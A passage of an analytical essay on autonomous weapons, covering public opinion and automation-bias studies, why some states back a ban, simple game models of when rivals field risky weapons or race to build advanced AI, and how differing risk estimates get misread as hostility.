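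The share of people who said they could not judge any of the six uses also varied, from 6.6 per cent in China to 28.5 per cent in France. People with a principled objection to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unanswered, so the raw averages may slightly overstate how permissive the public is. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically for their main results, which hardly changed when they excluded people who had answered none of the six.

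### How firm is public opposition?

Campaigners for a ban often cite much less favourable polls. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an article on American attitudes to "killer robots", mentions several that Ipsos conducted for Human Rights Watch, in which about 61 per cent of respondents across countries opposed the weapons. Those polls gave respondents little context, and context greatly affects people's answers.

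In one experiment, 999 Americans each read one version of a story about a UN-approved operation against insurgents, then chose between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one. People were generally averse to the autonomous drone, but support for it was far higher among those whose version described it as even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling people that a commander would answer for any civilian deaths made no clear difference.

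A government that could persuade its citizens that an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes would probably face little resistance at home. Since the government supplies much of the information people would use to judge this, it is another reason to doubt that public opinion drives policy. But the evidence from outside America is thin. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a notice of a newer cross-national experiment, notes that earlier experiments relied almost entirely on American respondents and often used terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, cites a 2024 study in Japan that found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

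### Confidence in the technology

Governments might also differ because some trust their engineers and operators more than others do. The best-known experiment on such trust predates the current generation of AI. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia, Sweden and the United States, and reported the results in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, sometimes wrong, that the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer or keep it.

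People who knew least about AI tended to ignore its advice, those who knew a little were the most easily swayed, and those who knew most were more selective. In the statistical model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice rose from 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI to 25 per cent in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The last figure is the least certain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake.

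If armies behave like these individuals, those that have just begun to use AI would be the most overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different levels of knowledge, not countries with different policies, so their result does not show that Russians are more prone to automation bias than Swedes, or how prone generals are to it.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change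 their answer when the description said that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, but this had little effect on the public.

Training may explain why the cadets were harder to mislead, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were already better at recognising aircraft before they received any advice, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, although they were still harder to mislead after the researchers adjusted for this. They also took the test three years later than the public did. If training did help, it helped only against bad advice, because the cadets were just as likely as the public to reject good advice. Still, the result is consistent with what Hawley found in the Patriot batteries, and suggests that two armies with the same weapon could face quite different risks.

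Serving officers seem to trust AI conditionally. Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024) found that American service members doubted the merits of working alongside AI in a hypothetical war with a near-equal enemy. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) tested officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found a similar mixture of conditions for trusting AI in high-level decisions. In Turunen's survey, *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a person stayed on the loop. Military necessity influenced their attitudes most.

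Nobody appears to have asked officers in the United States, China and Russia the same questions, so we can't yet tell whether those governments disagree because their armies trust the technology to different degrees. The Chinese specialists who wrote in professional journals about their worries over data and testing do not sound more confident than American officers.

### Experience of accidents

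Accidents with autonomous weapons do not necessarily lead a country to support a ban. The United States has the best-documented record of them, including the Patriot shootings of 2003, and it opposes a ban. Austria and Mexico support a ban without having a comparable record. The comparison is partly unfair, because only countries that operate these weapons can have accidents with them. Russia and China may also have had accidents that they never disclosed.

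Accidents change behaviour mostly in the unit or service concerned, as when the US Air Force restricted the Patriot batteries in 2003. The Pentagon later wrote rules for testing and training, which make sense for an organisation that wants to keep the weapon.

Different accidents can also lead officers to different conclusions about how much to trust a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Studying this case may make an officer want people to question the machine less, while studying the Patriot shootings may have the opposite effect.

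### Who commands the army

Relations between political leaders and their armed forces could make a state more or less willing to deploy autonomous weapons. Civilian leaders might restrain officers who want every available weapon. But leaders who distrust their soldiers might prefer machines, because soldiers can refuse orders or join coups. One argument is that the Communist Party's hold on China's army should make Beijing cautious, but a party that wants such control might also prefer machines to soldiers.

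A country's type of government is a poor guide to whether it supports a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel are democracies, Russia is not, and all three oppose a ban. Supporters include Austria, a settled democracy, and Pakistan, where the army has great political power. The United States also fits poorly with the idea that civilian leaders restrain the military. In 2026 its civilian defense secretary was pressing the forces to adopt AI faster, whereas many of the service members Lushenko studied had been skeptical. Civilian control can speed up deployment under one defense secretary and slow it under another, so it explains changes within a country over time much better than lasting differences between countries.

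### Sharing the danger without the weapon

The clearest division is between countries with advanced military AI programmes and those without. *Algorithmic Aversion?* lists the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Singapore and South Korea among the leaders. None of the most prominent supporters of a broad prohibition is on that list. China supports a ban in principle, but one so narrow that China would have to give up almost nothing.

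In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed talks on a binding treaty to preserve meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. In 2023 Brazil and Mexico backed a declaration by Latin American and Caribbean states calling for urgent negotiations on prohibitions and regulations. In 2024 Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, called the arrival of autonomous weapons "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", referring to the physicist who led the making of the first atomic bombs. He wanted countries to agree on rules while they still could, and to leave life-and-death decisions to people.

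Austria, Brazil and Mexico have a good practical case for a ban. If a malfunction started a war between two great powers, it would damage trade and security far beyond them. Cheap autonomous weapons could also spread to militias and criminals, a particular concern for Mexico, where drug cartels already attack with small drones. Austria has friendly neighbours, and neither Brazil nor Mexico expects a neighbour to invade. All three would therefore share the dangers of autonomous weapons but gain little from owning them. Israel faces the same dangers but would have to weigh them against the protection its automated defences provide from rockets.

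Some arguments for a ban do not depend on how likely a weapon is to go wrong. Besides citing the risk of accidents, supporters argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible when a machine kills unlawfully, and that letting an algorithm kill people violates their dignity. Better software would not answer the dignity objection. An Austrian and an American official could therefore agree on the probability of losing control and still disagree about a ban, because the Austrian would reject even a weapon that worked perfectly.

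Diplomatic tradition may also matter. Austria, Brazil and Mexico were among the leading sponsors of the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Their diplomats have long experience of campaigning against weapons that other countries own, and might have opposed autonomous weapons whether or not a ban served their countries' interests. The influence of this tradition is hard to separate from self-interest, because a country without nuclear weapons gives up little by banning them.

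Most countries without advanced programmes also lack dangerous neighbours, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a threat from the effect of having the weapons. Pakistan is the most useful case because in 2013 it had a dangerous neighbour but no technological lead to protect, and it asked for a ban. This suggests that the prospect of an advantage matters more than the presence of an enemy, though one country is a small sample.

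### Do governments choose the weapon first?

Governments may decide which weapons they want before they judge the risk, not after, as the argument has assumed so far. A defence ministry that already wants an autonomous weapon has a strong incentive to conclude that testing can make it safe, while a government that has no such weapons loses nothing by calling them uncontrollable.

*“Autonomous weapons” as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play* (Bächle and Bareis, 2022) examines the public strategies and position papers of China and the United States, and concludes that both deliberately use differing definitions of autonomous weapons to serve national interests. Later statements fit this pattern. The narrow definitions that China and Russia prefer would probably exclude many of their own weapons, and the Pentagon decides for itself which risks are "acceptable".

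A government may benefit from a definition without having chosen it for that reason. Almost any definition will suit somebody, and public documents rarely show what officials believed when they wrote them. Sincere belief could also produce the same pattern, since a government that thinks autonomous weapons are controllable is more likely to build them. Belief and weapons development probably influence each other. Engineers who work on a weapon for years learn its real strengths, but their careers also come to depend on it.

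The most direct evidence for separating the two explanations would be dated internal documents showing whether officials assessed the risk before or after they committed money to a weapon. If their estimate of the danger fell once a programme had a budget, without any new test results, their wish for the weapon was probably influencing the estimate. They were probably learning from the tests if the estimate fell after successful ones.

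If a government cancelled a promising weapon because it could not control it, and accepted a military disadvantage as a result, that would also be informative, because it would be hard to accuse the government of saying what suited it. The restriction on Patriot in 2003 comes close, though it was a wartime order by one service and not a national policy. Similarly, if a country kept calling for a ban after developing a useful autonomous weapon of its own, that would show that its objection had never depended on lacking one.

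Researchers could also follow officers before and after their superiors assign them to a weapons programme, and compare them with colleagues who went elsewhere. If the two groups began with similar views and only those who joined the programme became less worried, working on the weapon had changed their judgement. To find out whether they had learned something about the weapon or merely become attached to it, the researchers could show both groups the same bad test results and see who took them seriously.

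## When does fear of a rival outweigh fear of losing control?

A government may field an autonomous weapon it believes is dangerous because it expects to be worse off facing a rival's weapon without one of its own. A simple rule, with invented numbers, illustrates this trade-off.

### A fielding rule

Suppose two states can each field the same kind of autonomous weapon. A state fields it if

(1 − q)a + qv > pC

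Here q is the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will field the weapon. The gain from fielding it alone is a, and v is the loss the state avoids by matching a rival that has fielded it. The state's estimate of the chance of losing control of its own weapon is p, and C is the loss if that happens.

Suppose a is 2, v is 8 and C is 100, so that falling behind hurts four times as much as getting ahead helps. A state that is sure its rival will hold back (q = 0) should accept a p of up to 2 per cent. If it thinks the odds are even (q = 0.5), the limit is 5 per cent, and if it is sure the rival will field (q = 1), the limit is 8 per cent. The limit rises only because the state thinks its rival is more likely to field, since the weapon is equally dangerous in all three cases.

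Suppose the two states disagree about the danger. State A puts p at 1 per cent, which is below the lowest limit, so it fields its weapons at once. State B puts p at 5 per cent and holds back as long as it expects A to do the same. Once A fields its weapons, B's limit rises to 8 per cent, so B follows, although it still thinks the chance of losing control is 5 per cent.

The table shows the result of each combination of choices, with A's first. Each state judges by its own estimate and counts only accidents with its own weapon.

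| | B holds back | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −8, −3 |
| A fields | 1, −8 | −1, −5 |

When both states field the weapons, neither gains an advantage and both risk an accident. A ends at −1 and B at −5, whereas both would have been at 0 if neither had fielded them. B was still sensible to follow A, because holding back would have left it at −8.

A went wrong by treating B's choice as fixed, when B fielded because A did. If A had foreseen this, it would have compared −1 with 0 and held back, provided it trusted B to hold back too. B had good reason to hold back, since fielding first would have left it at −3 even if A had never responded. But A can work this out only if it knows that B puts the risk at 5 per cent. If A assumes that B shares its own estimate of 1 per cent, it will expect B to field at the first opportunity.

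The faster A could respond to B fielding the weapon, the less A needs to trust B. If A could not catch up after B fielded first, holding back would risk a loss of 8 to avoid a loss of 1, so A should hold back only if it thought the chance of B fielding was below one in eight. If A could respond at once, it would lose nothing by waiting, because the worst result would be the −1 it would get by fielding now. Keeping a tested weapon in storage could therefore make restraint less risky for A, although the stockpile might alarm B. A has more reason to field if B would be slow to follow. If the gains and risks are spread evenly over time, A benefits from fielding whenever it expects to be the only side with the weapon for more than half of the weapon's service life.

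B needs reassurance as well. If it thinks A is more likely than not to field, its own limit rises above 5 per cent and it will field first. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a model in which reassurance has similar value among companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. A state would find it hard to make such a commitment convincing because a rival cannot easily inspect its software.

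### When does information make a race safer?

The fielding rule takes p as given, but a state can also choose how much risk to run. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in a journal in 2016). Their model describes teams racing to build the first advanced AI, but they say it can also apply to other races in which coming first brings a large advantage.

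Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

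The teams take more risks when enmity is high and when cutting corners counts for more than skill. Extra teams usually add danger too. The effect of information is more surprising. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. The highest capability a team can have is μ, so skill matters more when μ is larger.

| What each team knows | High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
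|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. If both teams can see each other's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the other is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. However, when enmity is lower and skill is rewarded less, seeing both teams' capability can be safer than seeing only one's own.

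These results assume that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption with a variable called decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Open information is still more dangerous than secrecy in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals. It is safer when the race is less decisive, because states that are far apart learn that they have little reason to compete, and states that are evenly matched gain too little from cutting corners.

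Emery-Xu and colleagues chose two Cold War episodes to illustrate their model, so the episodes are not a test of it. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Secrecy had made the race worse. Openness had a similar effect when the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed the US government that the Soviets were further along than it had thought, and President Dwight Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project.

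Autonomous weapons are probably among the less decisive technologies, because a rival can copy a new drone or learn to jam it. If so, showing a rival what one's weapons can do would more often calm the race than intensify it. But governments act on how decisive they believe the race is. Kempkey and colleagues argue that states are more likely to take risky, irreversible steps when they think they have little time to gain an advantage. The Department of War wrote in its January 2026 strategy that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". The second claim does not follow from the first. If the race has no end, a small lead this year decides very little and is a poor reason to take a large risk.

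### Can a safer weapon make an accident more likely?

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, is closer to a decision about whether to field a weapon. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and each can see how much the other knows. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race. A state can deploy the technology safely if it waits until it has fully mastered it.

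Making the technology safer can increase the overall danger. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states always used their most powerful version if each use had less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither deployed anything while one was ahead, and both used only the safer version if they drew level. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would make each use safer but a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then always use their most powerful version.

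The fielding rule has the same feature. A state that puts p at 9 per cent never fields the weapon, even if its rival does. If better testing brings p down to 7 per cent, the state will follow its rival, and its chance of an accident rises from zero to 7 per cent. By its own reckoning the state is slightly better off, at −7 instead of −8, but people near the weapon might be worse off. Partial improvements may therefore fail to reduce the danger, but large enough ones reduce it in both models, so this is not an argument against testing.

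The other main result is that a state that is behind waits when enmity is moderate or its technology is too poor to offer much chance of winning. It gambles when enmity is high and its technology works fairly well. In that case, a race between level rivals can be safer than one with a clear leader, because a laggard that catches up can get the same performance at less risk. Openness could help by bringing two bitter rivals level, but it could also make a hopeless laggard capable enough to have a reason to gamble.

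In the basic version of this model, a disaster hurts both states, so one may deploy early partly to end the race before the other does something reckless. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which an accident harms only the state that deployed the technology, as in the fielding rule. Even in that version, competition could lead both states to take risks that left them worse off than if they had been able to commit to caution, as happened to A and B.

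Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled when states would stop racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and compared the harm of a catastrophe with the value of winning. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, racing is the only stable outcome if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, a state will pause if it trusts the other to pause as well. States with a p between 2 and 8 per cent are in a similar position under the fielding rule, since each would field the weapon if the other did but doesn't want to go first.

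The superintelligence figures do not carry over to drones, since an uncontrolled superintelligence could ruin everybody while a stray drone usually harms the people near it. All of these models also assume that both sides have the same view of the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) state this assumption openly in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. The published models therefore give the least coverage to the case of A and B, in which one state is relaxed about the weapon and the other is worried.

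### What the rule leaves out

A government may not count harm to other people. If 80 of the 100 units of harm from an accident would fall on foreign civilians whom the government ignores, its C is only 20. The highest p it will accept then rises from 2 to 10 per cent if its rival holds back, and from 8 to 40 per cent if its rival fields the weapon. This may partly explain why Russia tolerates more autonomy in drones that fly far beyond its own troops.

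A rival's accident can also hurt a state that has been careful. *Technology Roulette* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, points out that deterrence discourages attacks but not accidents. Matching A's weapons does not protect B if one of A's drones goes astray. CNAS therefore recommends that the United States help its opponents keep control of their technology, which is sound advice as long as the help does not also make the weapons much more effective.

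Autonomous weapons can also do harm when they work as intended. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that leaders will find wars easier to start when fewer of their own soldiers die in them. The harm from more wars could then outweigh the lives saved in each one, even if the weapons harmed no more civilians than human soldiers do. Neither p nor C includes this harm, because it doesn't involve a loss of control.

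Haste can also raise p. If B rushes to follow A and its risk rises from 5 to 7 per cent, following still makes sense, but B ends at −7. If the risk rises to 9 per cent, B would do better to fall behind. Its officials might field the weapon anyway because they are relying on an estimate from earlier, unhurried tests. Stafford and colleagues cite a precedent from the Second World War, when the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets and aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

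The Pentagon's current strategy encourages this kind of haste. The Department of War lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, and wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. It also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It is unclear whether the board could waive any part of Directive 3000.09, which requires the senior review of autonomous weapons. The directive is not a statute, and the strategy does not mention it. If Congress wrote the review into law, as a Senate committee has proposed, the board could not waive it.

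The White House's June memorandum was more careful. It brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. An office that follows both documents has to test properly while also treating testing as a possible obstacle.

The rule also assumes that a state has a single set of interests. Under the January strategy, officials rank many AI projects by speed and impact and report on their progress every month. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much the forces use an AI system and how much it helps their missions, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A programme manager who waits for another round of tests could therefore lose money to another office, whatever China does. Elections can also distort the choice. Roussel and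 colleagues note that a party trying to keep power may make short-term decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

Finally, a state can field a weapon in a limited way. Suppose B puts its weapon only on ships, to defend them against missiles. If this recovers 6 of the 8 units that B would lose by falling behind, and the chance of losing control is 1 per cent, B ends at −3. That is better than the −5 it gets from fielding the weapon everywhere or the −8 from not fielding it at all.

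Zachary Kallenborn makes a similar case in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* and proposes sorting the weapons by how likely they are to err and how much an error would harm civilians. He puts defensive turrets at sea in the lowest tier and weapons that use machine learning to attack people in a higher one. Where a weapon is used matters at least as much as whether its purpose is defensive. Patriot, also a defensive weapon, shot down two friendly aircraft because it was operating in crowded airspace.

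States can also limit deployment by fielding autonomous weapons only alongside soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues favour this, but they warn that "human-in-the-loop" increasingly means a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. Keeping soldiers nearby would do little to prevent accidents if that were all they did.

### What has made states hold back?

Documented cases of a government cancelling an autonomous weapon because it feared losing control of it are hard to find. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. Fear may well have played a part, but armies also had a simpler reason to wait if the software was worse than a pilot. The restraint was never complete. Israel's Harpy had been hunting radars without supervision since the 1990s.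 According to a UN report, a Turkish Kargu-2 drone autonomously hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020, although Turkey denied using it that way.

The history of Patriot fits the rule better. In 1991, Iraq's ballistic missiles raised v, the harm from being too slow, and the US Army came to rely on automatic mode despite a risk it already had reason to know about. By the time the Air Force restricted the batteries in 2003, friendly-fire shootings had raised the estimate of p. It probably also mattered that the Air Force had more to lose from another mistake than the Army units operating the missiles, because its own crews were flying in the same airspace.

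Fear of error also explains why foreign customers asked the South Korean company DoDAAM to require a password before its sentry gun could fire. They kept the gun, and the added delay probably made it little less useful, since an operator watching a border usually has a few seconds to spare. When there is less time, as with incoming missiles, even cautious armies have tended to let the weapon fire on its own.

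Older evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where C is far larger. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they will not hand launch decisions to AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear state would keep to this. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The rule would predict this, since such states have the most to fear from a rival's first strike.

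Eisenhower faced the same trade-off with nuclear weapons. He authorised American commanders in Europe to use them if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they could not reach him, even though he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a war by mistake. According to Stafford and colleagues, he kept the decision secret, so he can't have meant it to deter Moscow. He seems to have worried more that his forces would be unable to respond to an invasion than that an officer would disobey orders.

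A project begun out of fear of a rival can continue after that rival is defeated. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the US government to delay while scientists did more calculations. They found this very unlikely, but some of them remained worried until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the hurry partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress, yet Germany had surrendered two months before the test in July 1945. By then a lower q no longer made much difference, because the war with Japan continued and a project of that size was hard to stop.

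Biological weapons show that fear of losing control can limit the use of a weapon without preventing its development. One explanation for their rarity in war is that they are likely to infect the side that uses them, which is a very direct form of the risk of losing control. The Soviet Union still ran a large secret programme, and pathogens escaped from its laboratories several times.

The closest thing to a ban on an autonomous weapon is the Ottawa Convention, which bans landmines designed to kill people. It allows anti-vehicle mines, which need much more pressure to explode. Landmines are very simple, but Kallenborn counts them as autonomous because a sensor, not a person, sets them off, although the Pentagon's directive leaves them out. Many governments agreed to the partial ban because anti-personnel mines went on killing civilians long after wars had ended, and because giving them up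 seemed a small sacrifice. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all moved to leave the convention, citing the threat from Russia, although the mines were no better at distinguishing soldiers from children than when those countries joined.

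## How can a different view of the risk be misread as hostile intent?

A government that sees a rival field armed drones has to guess why. If it assumes the rival sees the same danger in them that it does, it may mistake the rival's trust in the technology for a plan to attack. Finland and its neighbours were easy to believe when they said they wanted landmines for defence, because a minefield cannot cross a border. Outsiders have much more trouble working out what an armed drone, which can cross one, is for and how much it does without its operator.

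### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, and each state arms because it cannot be sure what its neighbours intend. The neighbours cannot be sure what it intends either, so they arm too, and all of them end up less safe even if none of them wants a war.

Robert Jervis compared two models of rivalry in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states are afraid, and threats make matters worse by confirming their fears. In the deterrence model, one state is greedy, and concessions make matters worse by encouraging it. A military build-up looks much the same in both, but the response that suits a frightened rival is wrong for a greedy one.

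In a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether other states can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one, and on whether attacking is easier than defending. If they cannot tell and attack has the advantage, the situation is "doubly dangerous", because even a state that only wants to keep what it has will behave like an aggressor. Leaders' beliefs about which side has the advantage can matter as much as the truth. Before 1914, European strategists wrongly believed that attack had the advantage, and they armed and planned accordingly.

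It is unclear whether autonomous weapons favour attack or defence. Trophy protects the tank that carries it, while a large number of cheap drones might exhaust an enemy's air defences. Critics of Jervis object that most weapons can serve either purpose. Charles Glaser replied that the useful test is whether attackers fare better when both sides have a weapon than when neither does. By that test, a drone that dives on tanks could help the defender overall, because an invader needs tanks more than a defender does. But a government can seldom apply this test to a rival's new drones with much confidence.

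### What an observer cannot see

Software makes the observer's task even harder. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, described a "double-distinguishability problem" in a reply to Brookings scholar Sisson's essay *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The same AI software may run in civilian and military networks, and outsiders can hardly tell which military drones use AI. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, had the same difficulty judging how sophisticated China's supposedly autonomous weapons are.

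Satellite images can show how many drones are on an airfield but not whether they choose their own targets. Ukrainian examiners needed captured drones to discover that Russia's later V2U models had no modem. In peacetime a rival has no wreckage to examine. Even if it did, finding a modem would show only that an operator could intervene, not that the operator had to.

This also makes restraint hard to prove. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, in another reply to Sisson, wrote that asserting human control is not enough, because in many supposedly supervised systems the person only gives formal approval. A state could let a rival inspect its software, but Kahl warned that this might expose weaknesses or help spies. Governments therefore have to judge each other largely by what they can observe, such as when a rival fields a weapon and what its officials say about it.

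### What fielding and restraint seem to reveal

The two states from the fielding rule show how this misreading can happen. State A puts the chance of losing control of the weapon at 1 per cent, and State B puts it at 5 per cent. Such a gap is plausible because, as Sisson points out, there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis caused by AI. For both states, an accident would mean a loss of 100, fielding the weapon when the rival does not is worth 2, and fielding it when the rival does avoids a loss of 8.

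Suppose A deploys the weapon while B is still holding back. A estimates the expected loss from an accident at 1, so a gain of 2 justifies deployment. But if B assumes that A shares its 5 per cent estimate, A appears to have accepted an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 2, and B will look for another explanation for A's decision. The table lists four, each of which changes one number and keeps B's assumptions about the rest.

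| Possible explanation | What would have to be true | How A looks to B |
|---|---|---|
| A gains more from being ahead | The gain is above 5, not 2 | Aggressive |
| A expects B to field, or thinks it already has | A puts the chance above 50 per cent | Suspicious |
| A ignores much of the harm from an accident | A counts less than 40 of the 100 units | Reckless |
| A thinks the weapon is safer than B does | A puts the risk below 2 per cent | Confident |

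A is merely confident, but B has ruled out that explanation by assuming that A shares its estimate of the risk. The most alarming alternative is aggression, because a gain above 5 suggests that A has a use in mind for its lead, such as threatening B.

A little doubt about how A judges the risk would make a large difference to what B concludes when A fields the weapon first. Suppose B starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that A is aggressive and would gain 6 from being ahead, and a 90 per cent chance that A is content and would gain only 2. For simplicity, this example leaves out suspicion and recklessness. If B is certain that A puts the risk at 5 per cent, only an aggressive A would field the weapon first, so seeing A do so makes B certain that A is aggressive. If B instead allows a 30 per cent chance that A trusts the weapon enough to field it for a gain of 2, then out of 100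 such rivals, 10 aggressive ones and 27 content ones would field it. The chance that A is aggressive is then 10 in 37, or 27 per cent.

B would follow A in either case, since matching A avoids a loss of 8. The misreading has more effect on a state that puts the risk at 9 per cent and would normally hold back even after A had fielded its weapon. If that state decides that A is hostile, it may conclude that falling behind would mean a loss of 12 instead of 8, and field a weapon it considers too dangerous. It also has less reason to share testing methods with A, because better tests would now seem to help an attacker.

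A can misjudge B too. A puts the risk at 1 per cent, and at that level any state that gains 2 from being ahead should field the weapon at once, yet B has not. If A assumes that B shares its estimate, it will conclude that B cannot build the weapon or is hiding one. B's explanation that the weapon is too dangerous will sound like an excuse. Either conclusion gives A a reason to field the weapon, because A can expect a long lead if B cannot build one and needs to match B if it already has one. A also loses its best reason for waiting, which was the belief that B would wait too.

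When B does follow, A will take this as proof that B was preparing all along, and B will see A's refusal to withdraw the weapon as proof of hostile aims. Events will have matched both governments' predictions, so neither will have much reason to re-examine its assumptions.

This misreading depends on governments assuming that their rivals see the danger as they do. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how many others share their opinions, but governments employ analysts partly to correct such mistakes. Several public interpretations of American and Chinese conduct give some idea of whether the analysts succeed.

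### How Beijing read the Pentagon's demands

On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, about the Pentagon's dispute with its AI suppliers. According to Xinhua, the question referred to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" was among the choices that risked "technological runaway". Jiang added that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true", according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world*. Jiang also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty.

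Jiang's answer portrayed the United States as both reckless and aggressive. It did not consider that American officials may have more confidence in their technology and safeguards. It also accepted the word "unrestricted", although the Pentagon had asked for "all lawful purposes" and said it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. Chinese officials may have believed the stronger wording or merely found it useful, and we cannot tell which from a press conference.

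American forces had recently captured Venezuela's president and attacked Iran. A Chinese official could conclude from those operations that the United States was willing to use force, without misjudging how risky it thought AI was. The case therefore fits the mechanism only in part, because the charge of aggression did not depend on guessing American motives from a decision to field a weapon.

The charge of recklessness also came from critics who were not rivals. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits "a clear sign" that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Sun Chenghao, quoted in Fudan Development Institute's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, offered a milder explanation, saying that punishing companies for keeping their safeguards encourages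 the industry to put contracts before constraints. That could make American weapons more dangerous even if nobody in Washington wanted to attack anyone.

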